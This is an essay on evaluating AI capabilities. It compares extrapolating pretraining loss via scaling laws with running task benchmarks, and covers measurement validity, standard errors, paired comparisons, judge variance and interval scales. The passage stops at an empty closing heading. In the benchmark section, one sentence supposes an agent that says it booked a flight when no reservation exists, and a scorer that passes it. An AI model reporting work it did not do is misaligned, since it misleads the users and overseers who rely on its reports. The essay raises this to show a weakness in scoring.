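# Measuring AI capabilities with task benchmarks instead of extrapolating from loss

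## Loss, benchmarks and the case for a science of evaluation

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments that regulate them, can estimate what a system can do in two main ways. They can test it on tasks, for example by giving it faults in real software and counting the repairs that work. Or they can look at its training loss, a single number that falls smoothly as developers make systems larger, and infer its abilities from that. Loss is easy to record and unusually easy to predict. Task tests measure something much closer to what people want to know, but they cost more to build, become less useful over time, and give results that depend on how the tester runs them. The choice matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a developer has to pay for a training run before anybody can test the result.

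### Loss and its scaling law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs the model over very large amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, is a model's average penalty for predicting tokens over a large body of text. The penalty for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. If p is 0.25, the penalty is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), equal to 2 bits. The penalty is 0.11 nats if p is 0.9 and 4.61 nats if p is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. When researchers compute the loss on text held out of training, they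 call it validation or test loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 nats gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens.

No model can reduce the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she poured a cup of", for example, both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) therefore splits loss into an irreducible part, which estimates the entropy (the built-in unpredictability) of the text, and a reducible part, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and shrinks with better training.

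It responds with surprising regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computing power, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. The width and depth of the network made little difference within a wide range. In its simple form, with a term for the floor, the scaling law reads:

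L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and E is the irreducible floor. A and α are positive constants. A sets how far above the floor the loss lies for a given C, and α sets how quickly that excess shrinks as C grows. Subtracting E and taking logarithms turns the law into log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, a straight line with slope −α. People find loss convenient because they can train a few small models, draw this line and extend it.

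The exponent α tends to be small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power removes about 11% of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computing power. This makes it important to divide computing power well between model size and data, and much of the work on scaling laws has served that purpose. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the Chinchilla law, gives model size and data separate terms: L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Since computing power C is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed C can solve for the N and D that give the lowest loss.

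OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of the method. The company fitted a scaling law with a floor term to runs that used thousands of times less computing power than GPT-4. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any partial results from it, the company accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of internal code that was not in the training data.

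Still, the law is a fitted curve. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), there is no settled explanation of why cross-entropy falls as a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the law as a local empirical model because its slope differs between experimental regimes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a direct test of the Chinchilla law's forecasts, in which the law was fitted to smaller runs and its predictions were compared with larger ones. The errors grew as the gap in computing power widened, so even loss, which people choose for its predictability, can be predicted only over a limited range.

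### What a benchmark consists of

A task-specific benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, built to test one ability directly. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a widely used test of programming. Each item consists of a bug report from a popular open-source project and the project's code. The model attempts each item using a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent. After the model submits a solution, a scorer runs the project's own test suite and accepts the solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. The metric, which summarizes the results in one number, is the share of items solved.

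Every part of an evaluation can change the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. Scorers can be too lenient or too strict. A scorer that reads only the agent's messages would pass an agent that says it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database. On another benchmark, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the scorer marked it as a failure. The choice of metric matters because a model's results vary from run to run. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts and gets three tries at a task, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 98%, and the chance that all three do is 42%. Both figures describe the agent accurately, and which one a buyer needs depends on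 whether somebody will check the output before using it.

Three more terms come up often. Post-training is the training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), that shapes how a model answers and acts. Scaling laws for pretraining loss leave it out. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. For example, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, had slipped into GPT-4's training set, so it left that benchmark out of its results. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to above 80% in one year. Other tests last longer, such as ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best score under rigorous conditions was 39% in 2020 and 93% in 2026, according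 to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

### Surrogate or target, measurement or forecast

Loss is a surrogate metric, meaning that people measure it in place of the target capability because it is easier to measure or predict. The target capability is the ability on which some decision depends, such as repairing real software. A benchmark is closer to the target capability, though whether its score reflects that ability is a separate problem, called construct validity. One problem with loss is that it averages over all tokens, so a wrong digit that ruins a calculation counts as only one token among thousands.

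The evidence is mixed on how well pretraining loss predicts task performance. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that pretraining loss fell as the researchers increased model size, data or computing power, but performance on chemistry tasks varied a great deal with the task and the setting. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for ordinary language models. Runs of different sizes, with different ways of stretching the data, fell onto a single curve when the researchers plotted task results against validation loss. On harder tasks, such as school mathematics and programming, the small models scored close to chance, so the researchers plotted the loss on the correct answer instead of the share of correct answers. This makes the result a little weaker, because it shows that one kind of loss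 predicts another on those tasks, not that loss predicts success.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers a condition that may reconcile some of these findings: loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This is useful to a developer comparing models within one series, but of little use to an outsider comparing models from two companies, because the companies train on different text.

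Choosing between loss and benchmarks is separate from choosing whether to measure an existing model or forecast one that doesn't exist yet. Both loss and benchmarks are used for both purposes, though people often assume that loss is for forecasting and benchmarks are only for measuring.

| | A model that exists | A model not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (loss) | Compute the loss on text kept out of training | Extend a fitted scaling law to a larger budget |
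| Target (task score) | Run the benchmark | Extrapolate the scores of smaller or earlier models |

People tend to forget that benchmark scores can be extrapolated too, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of training compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training had finished. The predictions were close for most groups; the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Excluding the hardest problems is a limitation, because a trend can't be fitted to pass rates near zero, and the abilities that small models lack entirely are often the ones people most want to predict. Evaluators also extrapolate time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working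 time, that models can complete. Preferring benchmarks to loss therefore doesn't require giving up on forecasting, but it is still unclear which quantity extrapolates well enough to be worth the effort.

Different decisions need different cells of the table. A forecast of loss is enough for a developer dividing a budget between a bigger model and more text. The decision to release a finished model depends on what that model can do, and so do the safety policies, often called Responsible Scaling Policies, in which companies tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. To prepare those safeguards before the model exists, a company needs a forecast of the target, which is the reason OpenAI gave for trying to predict more than loss. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose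 models with "high impact capabilities", which must be established with suitable technical tools, and requires those developers to evaluate their models for systemic risks. The Act uses the word "evaluation" for both measuring capabilities and looking for dangers.

### The call for a science of evaluation

In January 2024, *We need a Science of Evals*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that evaluations could not yet be trusted enough to support such decisions. "Evals" is short for evaluations, which Apollo has defined as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". In the post, Apollo considers whether test results would stand up in court if a company challenged a decision that kept its model off the market.

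Apollo thought not. It cited an experiment in which subtle changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of open models by up to 76 percentage points, and a report from Anthropic that relabelling answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could shift a score by about 5 points. It also worried about elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Safety testers often want an upper bound on a model's ability, and better prompting kept raising that bound. Google's Gemini Ultra had just set the record on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with a new way of combining sampled answers. Under a simpler method, a majority vote over 32 samples, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later Microsoft narrowly beat Gemini's record with another prompting technique. If the ranking of two models can depend on the technique, then a failure to find some dangerous ability may only show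 that nobody has found the right prompt.

A modest amount of extra training on a test's format would probably remove much of the sensitivity to spaces and brackets. Putting an upper bound on a model's abilities is harder, and it is also where Apollo's favourite comparison, aviation, fits least well. Apollo described a field that moved from early pioneers, through informal norms between about 1920 and 1950, to safety standards backed by statistics after about 1960. But an aircraft inspector wants assurance that a plane will fly safely within known ranges of temperature, pressure and speed, whereas a tester of dangerous abilities wants assurance that a model will fail at something whatever anybody types into it. The tester has far more conditions to cover.

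The list of questions that Apollo wanted a mature field to answer holds up better than the analogy. The questions are what precisely a test measures, how much of the possible input it covers, whether reruns give the same result, whether it can support a statistical guarantee (for instance, that a bad outcome is rarer than 1 in 10,000 under normal use), and how accurately results on current systems predict future ones. The last question makes forecasting part of the science of evaluation. Accordingly, Apollo Research's *An opinionated evals reading list* most warmly praises a paper that extracts a few common factors from many models' benchmark scores and uses them to predict the performance of larger models in the same family.

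Researchers who had been evaluating AI for years agreed with the aim but had mild objections to the framing. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter from that community, applauded the initiative and added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Burden (2024) replied more fully in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, arguing that the "evals" practised by safety organisations are a small subset of evaluation. They mostly look for faults by red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour, which cannot show that a system has no faults. The cognitive sciences have spent over a century working out how to measure abilities that nobody can observe directly, in people and in animals.

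Burden's central claim is that the purpose of evaluation is prediction, since calling a system fit for purpose means predicting how it will do on new tasks. An average score is a poor basis for such predictions. A model that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but if every item was trivial then neither is any good, and the average doesn't show how either would do on a new item. Older tools need to be adapted before they can be used on AI. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, places the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers on one scale, and it usually estimates difficulty from a large and stable population of people. AI models don't form such a population, because the frontier keeps moving and only a few models exist at each size.

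The historical complaint is partly fair. Burden and colleagues trace benchmarking back to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s and sort more than 125 papers into six traditions, one of which is safety-minded evals. Benchmarks typically report averages, while evals are used to find the worst case. But Apollo had credited earlier work, including image-recognition benchmarks and bias audits, and had mainly called the testing of dangerous capabilities young. Apollo was also not alone in wanting more rigour. Later that spring, the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt gave an invited conference talk on what the *2024 May AI Evaluation Digest* (2024) described as the emerging science of benchmarking.

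In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) say such a science needs theories that yield testable hypotheses and instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the test. They draw three practical lessons from the older aviation, medical and car industries.

Metrics have to track what happens in real use. Aircraft makers start with simulations and drug makers with staged trials, but monitoring continues after release. Trials had not settled whether COVID-19 vaccination carried a risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. An American database of vaccine side effects later helped to reveal cases, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

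Metrics also need refining, including the choice of what to measure. The car industry first blamed accidents on bad driving. Attention turned to "crashworthiness", the protection the car itself gives, only as deaths kept rising. In Europe, the idea later expanded to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

Institutions also need funding. A 1966 law gave the United States a road-safety agency that enforced standards and, by the early 1980s, had brought about the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres. AI testing has had nothing comparable, and its costs are rising. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours, but in 2022 one run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford University, over 30 models required $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours on high-end chips.

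All this is a reason not to rely on loss, which users never experience, but Weidinger and colleagues mainly criticize static benchmarks. They note that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. They also concede that AI is harder to evaluate than a car or a drug, because developers design it to be open-ended, with no single job to test, and because the same input can produce different outputs.

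Progress since then has been uneven. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 730 recommendations from 52 studies of evaluation practice, and finds agreement that reporting is weak but an unresolved tension between standard tests and tests that fit a particular purpose. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (October 2026) still reports that many evaluators never state what they are testing. Developers also rarely use the same benchmarks. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a survey of 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025; 63% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer.

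The same issue describes a more encouraging case, in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The benchmarks included a held-out set that CAISI had committed to in advance. The model was competitive on the benchmarks its developer had reported but did worse on the held-out set. CAISI combined the results using item response theory and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

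## What must be true for a score to show a capability

Suppose a model repairs 345 of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified. That result describes its performance on old bug reports from open-source projects. A company that concludes "this model can fix faults in real software" is making a claim about future bug reports, in code that the benchmark's builders never saw. The conclusion may well be right, but to support it the company must define the ability, show that the test measures it, and rule out luck.

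### From an idea to a number

Social scientists have long measured things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could check. The measurement instruments are the procedures and materials that produce numbers, and the measurements are those numbers.

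The background concept of "can fix faults in real software" is broad. Different people take "fault" to mean a crash with a clear error message, a security hole, or a program that has slowly become unusable. Fixing faults may also include recognising when the user has misread the manual and the software is working correctly, and writing repairs that colleagues can still understand in two years.

Systematization narrows all this to a definition. One possible definition is that the model, given a written report of a fault and the complete code of an established Python project, changes the code without human help so that the fault disappears and everything else keeps working. This definition has two indicators, the framework's term for observable variables: whether the fault is gone and whether anything else broke. It also needs a rule for combining them. If a repair counts only when the fault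 is gone and nothing else broke, a model gets no credit for fixing a crash if it also breaks the login page.

Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument. Here the instrument consists of a snapshot of each project's code, a scaffold, a time limit, tests that stand in for the two indicators, and a rule for scoring a model by the share of items it solves. Applying the instrument to a model gives the measurement, 345 out of 500. Before applying the instrument, someone has to decide which bug reports the claim is about and how to sample them. The framework traditionally leaves this step out because social scientists often receive their data ready-made, but people who test AI systems usually have to do it themselves.

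The levels help locate the source of a disagreement. A project maintainer who objects that unreadable repairs shouldn't count disagrees with the definition, which better tests won't resolve. An engineer who finds a wrong repair that passes the tests has found a problem with the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump from the background concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what the result measures. MATH and FrontierMath are both used to test mathematical reasoning, but MATH starts from problem-solving ability and FrontierMath from AI's potential contribution to research. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities*, want evaluators to specify the context of use and the metric with the same care. A repair tool for hospital records and one for a hobbyist's game would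 then need separate definitions of success.

Pretraining loss is a nearly ideal instrument because it has an exact formula and needs no judge. But it measures text prediction, so it is informative about software repair only through its correlation with some other measurement.

### Kinds of validity

Evaluators have to check a benchmark with indirect evidence because there is no list of models' true repair abilities to compare it with. They have to collect this evidence again when they use the benchmark for a new purpose.

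Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the important parts of a concept and nothing else. A repair benchmark made only of crashes in Python libraries has poor content validity for a bank whose worst faults are slow queries in an old database. Poor content validity usually results from choosing test content for convenience. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a tool-use benchmark that covers only the behaviour a program can easily score. In software repair, a program can't easily check how well the model explained a repair, even though it can check the repair itself.

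A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other sound measures of the same ability. To check this, experienced maintainers could review a sample of the model's repairs and decide which they would accept. If their decisions matched the definition above but disagreed with the test suite, the error would be in the suite. A disagreement between the benchmark and a test built on a different definition is harder to interpret, because it could come from the definitions or from the tests themselves.

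Discriminant validity requires results to differ from measures of things the test is not supposed to measure, such as memory. An evaluator could check for memory by asking models to name the file that needs changing without showing them the code. If the same models do well on this and on the benchmark, the benchmark score may partly reflect recall of old projects. Wallach and colleagues cite a similar finding that models' arithmetic results correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in their training data.

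Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test. For example, a company could have several models work on a month's bug reports, then count how many of each model's fixes its engineers were still using six months later. If the benchmark ranked the models in the same order as these counts, it would have some predictive validity for that company.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The answers showed the correlations that theory predicts, which is evidence of convergent validity. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But the questionnaires did not correctly rank the models by how they behaved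 on matched practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions, so anyone who relied on convergent validity alone would have chosen the wrong model.

Predictive validity matters most for decisions about deployment, but it is slow and expensive to establish. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the evidence is available.

### How many links each method needs

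Inferring a capability from loss requires three assumptions. The first is that the scaling law fitted to small runs holds for the large one. The second is that the relation between loss and task score, which researchers also learn from smaller models, stays the same. The third is that the score reflects the capability. Running a benchmark on the finished model requires only the third. Extending a trend in task scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 on HumanEval, requires the third and the assumption that the trend continues.

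| What has to hold | Loss extrapolated | Task scores extrapolated | Benchmark run on the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss curve continues | Yes | No | No |
| Loss keeps its relation to the score | Yes | No | No |
| The trend in scores continues | No | Yes | No |
| The score reflects the capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows how a benchmark can fail completely. If a model solves the items because it has seen the answers, running the test directly doesn't help. Forecasting the score from loss doesn't avoid this problem, because the forecast inherits every weakness of the benchmark. Even if the forecast is accurate, the score may not mean much. Forecasts from loss are also less reliable because the scaling law leaves out post-training.

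Caban puts a figure on such a chain for tests of agents by multiplying the shares of valid signal that each step keeps. If a pipeline loses 30% of the signal when somebody generates the tasks, 20% when software simulates the users and 25% when a model judges the results, then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 leaves 42%. Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem. It is a fair warning that small weaknesses accumulate, but it assumes that each link connects to the next.

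### Why sound links can make a broken chain

Reynolds argues that they often don't. Write Warr(C) for "the evidence is good enough to rely on inference C", and C₂ ∘ C₁ for making inference C₁ and then inference C₂. The principle is:

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

A chain of evidence may fail because its links don't connect. To check for this, Reynolds describes each end of a link by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two studies can both be about "the model's coding ability" and differ in all five. Reynolds writes about chains that start from benchmarks, but the check is just as useful for chains that start from loss. A developer may have good evidence for the loss its next base model will reach on its own held-out text. Other researchers may have good evidence relating loss to coding scores in models that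 had different training data. The two results concern the loss of different models on different text, so the first can't simply be used as an input to the second.

Vendors of legal research tools made this mistake when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the products retrieved text from trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues then tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The products did retrieve text, but nobody had shown that this made their answers reliable.

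Combining the results of two studies can also give a wrong prediction when both studies are correct and cover the same tasks. In an invented example, a strong model and a weak model each make 100 repairs, and the strong model introduces 10 new faults while the weak one introduces 40. Human reviewers catch 45 of these 50 faults, or 90%. Combining the two results predicts that 1 of the strong model's faults and 4 of the weak model's will survive review. But if the weak model's faults are all obvious and the reviewers catch every one, while the strong model's are subtle and the reviewers catch only half, then 5 faults survive for the strong model and none for the weak one. The combined prediction therefore ranks the models in the wrong order.

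The general formula shows what went missing. Let B be the benchmark result, D the state of the repair before review and Z its state afterwards. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states d before review. The review study measured P(Z | D), averaged over both models. Putting that in place of P(Z | D, B) is safe only if, once D is known, the benchmark result carries no further information about how review will go. In the invented case it carried a great deal.

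Reynolds uses the word "projectibility" for whether a particular step from observed to unobserved cases is justified. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that any set of observations fits several incompatible generalizations. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one is also "grue", which means green if somebody examined it before a certain date and blue otherwise. The two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, 345 repairs fit both "can fix faults in real software" and "can fix faults in popular Python projects whose history was in the training data". Another thousand repairs from the same projects would fit both equally well. A tester has to vary the suspected condition to separate them, for instance by using private code.

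A sceptic could call all this obvious, and Reynolds concedes that the existing theory of test validity already allows for it. A long chain can still be acceptable under the principle, because a developer who measures loss and the final outcome for enough different models can test the whole chain at once. In practice, I find the alternative that Reynolds calls replacement most useful. A company samples its own bug reports, runs the model with its own reviewers, and counts the faults that remain. This trial makes the benchmark and the loss unnecessary for that one decision, though it doesn't show whether either was a good guide.

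### The error of a single score

Luck enters because a benchmark contains only some of the items it might have contained. If a model has probability p of solving an item, the result on one item has variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independent items has the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 69% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 65% to 73%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

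Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies the formula by treating the items as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. Whether that is appropriate depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gives error bars that are too wide, because the choice of items adds no uncertainty and the only noise comes from the model answering differently on different runs. Generalized accuracy needs wider bars, and NIST found that some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who want to know about real software nearly always want generalized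 accuracy.

Running each item several times reduces the noise from the model but not the noise from the choice of items. In an example by Miller, where item difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per item cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness in its answers) just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between items.

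None of these formulas covers a fault that affects the whole test. If the test suite accepts bad repairs, adding items only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Now suppose that one model scores 65% and another 69% on the same 500 items. If the two results were independent, their variances would add:

SE = √(0.65 × 0.35/500 + 0.69 × 0.31/500) ≈ 0.030

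The gap is 4 points with a standard error of 3, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +10. The lower-scoring model could therefore be the better one.

But the results aren't independent, because both models tend to solve the easy items and fail the hard ones. Suppose they disagree on only 60 items, of which the higher-scoring model alone solves 40 and the other alone solves 20. Give each item +1 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 where the models agree. The average is still 20/500, or 4 points, but the standard error is now

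SE = √((60/500 − 0.04²)/500) ≈ 0.015

The interval shrinks to between 1 and 7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. The 440 items on which the models agree don't help show which is better, and the paired calculation stops them from adding noise. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no further testing.

A paired comparison of two models requires knowing which items each one solved. If they score 65% and 69% on 500 items, the number of items that only one of them solved could be anywhere from 20 to 330, and the paired standard error could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.6 points.

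### The case for publishing item-level results

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that evaluators should publish results for each item, and they have started a repository, OpenEval, to collect them. Item-level results allow paired comparisons and can reveal large changes that a total hides. Reynolds examines data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the average score was under 1 percentage point, but the median size of the change on individual items was nearly 7 points, because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. A user whose work resembles the items that got worse could not see that decline in the average.

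Item-level results also help to find faults in the benchmark. NIST used the answers of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either different questions are hard for models and for people, or the labels are unreliable. The average score would not have revealed either problem. Researchers can also use item-level results to look for common factors behind scores.

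A table of item numbers with a pass or fail for each model is enough for a paired comparison, and publishing it needn't cause contamination because it doesn't reveal the questions. Where researchers also need to see the items, Reynolds suggests controlled access or independent auditors.

### Clusters, small benchmarks and unreliable judges

The standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) assumes that items are independent. Items often come in groups, such as ten questions about one passage or many bug reports from one software project. A model that understands the passage will probably get most of its questions right, so those ten questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors correct for this by accounting for how much scores within a group vary together. Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions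 about 588 passages, the standard error about tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, because many of its items come from the same projects. With groups of equal size m and a correlation r between items in a group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If m were 40 and r only 0.05, the standard error would rise from 2.1 points to about 3.6.

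The usual confidence interval is also less reliable on small benchmarks, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they did so less often. This affects the tests closest to real work, which are short because they are expensive to build. For example, MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks.

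If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, p(1 − p) is zero and the usual formula gives an uncertainty of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Both put the lower limit for 20 out of 20 at about 84%. The case of 0 out of 20 matters more for safety, because a model that fails 20 dangerous tasks could still succeed on about 16% of similar ones. The usual formula is fine for a few thousand independent items, so Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller only about short tests. They also found that the clustered correction doesn't make the usual intervals reliable when data are scarce.

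Adding items to a benchmark does not reduce errors that come from the scoring. Many benchmarks use another language model as a judge, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of items. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for about 44% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. In Messing's safety and political examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Using three judges and three wordings of the prompt halved the error, at nine times the cost. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge, the items caused most of the variance and the prompts very little. This favours benchmarks scored by software, such as SWE-bench Verified,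 although a flawed test suite can still produce consistently wrong scores.

### Measures without equal units

Good statistics can establish that one model is better than another, but many public arguments are about how much better it is and whether progress is speeding up. Lewis (August 2026) argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that such questions cannot be answered with any existing measure. They require an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do for temperature.

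Each point on a benchmark score represents one more correct item, but points don't represent equal amounts of ability. Somebody who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets 4, but it makes little sense to call them 50% better. Lewis separates two steps: from the measurement to the thing it measures, and from that thing to what people care about. A ranking can be right even if both steps are imprecise, but comparing the sizes of gaps requires both to be almost exact.

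Loss has the same problem, even though its units are precise. A drop of 0.1 nats is always the same improvement in prediction, but it may bring a large gain in ability at one level of loss and hardly any at another. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is measured in exact units but is only weakly related to intelligence, so we don't conclude that a person who reacts twice as fast is twice as clever.

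More elaborate scales don't escape. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ an S-shaped curve. The curve decides what counts as an equal step. With α = 1, going from 27% to 50% is one unit and going from 50% to 88% is two. Epoch's own comparison found that a straight line cut off at both ends fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve. Lewis accepts that changing the curve in this way would leave the broad picture alone. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without it, the data fix only the order of the models.

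Time horizons are measured in minutes, but equal differences in minutes may not be equal differences in capability. The evaluation organisation METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it was about 1.3 doublings, which sounds much more ordinary. Lewis also points out that the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost in line with the share of METR's tasks that models complete, with each doubling corresponding to about 6 percentage points. The steep exponential chart and the nearly straight one therefore show much the same data on different scales.

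The shape of a curve alone doesn't establish that AI progress is exponential or has slowed down, because stretching the vertical axis can turn one shape into the other. But a smooth stretch doesn't remove a sudden bend, and both the Epoch index and the time horizon bend upwards in 2024. Lewis suggests that the tests changed then. Benchmark builders began to favour mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the newest models, and benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If so, the two measures share a distortion and don't confirm each other. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would also fit it.

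The best reply came from a commenter on Lewis's essay, who objected that temperature is less simple than it looks. Different thermometers give scales that agree only at the points where people calibrate them to agree. For some purposes, going from 10 to 100 kelvin is more like going from 100 to 1,000 than like rising another 90. Engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, then build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements and check it constantly. On this view, a scale doesn't need equal units of "capability" as long as it predicts something that has its own units, such as hours of work saved or break-ins completed.

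That answers the practical worry, and Lewis similarly recommends asking about specific areas, such as cybersecurity, and using measures suited to each. It doesn't justify claims about the speed of AI progress in general. Using real units also doesn't make a trend safe to extrapolate. Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary available, but another commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on trend, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

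## How a task score is computed from loss

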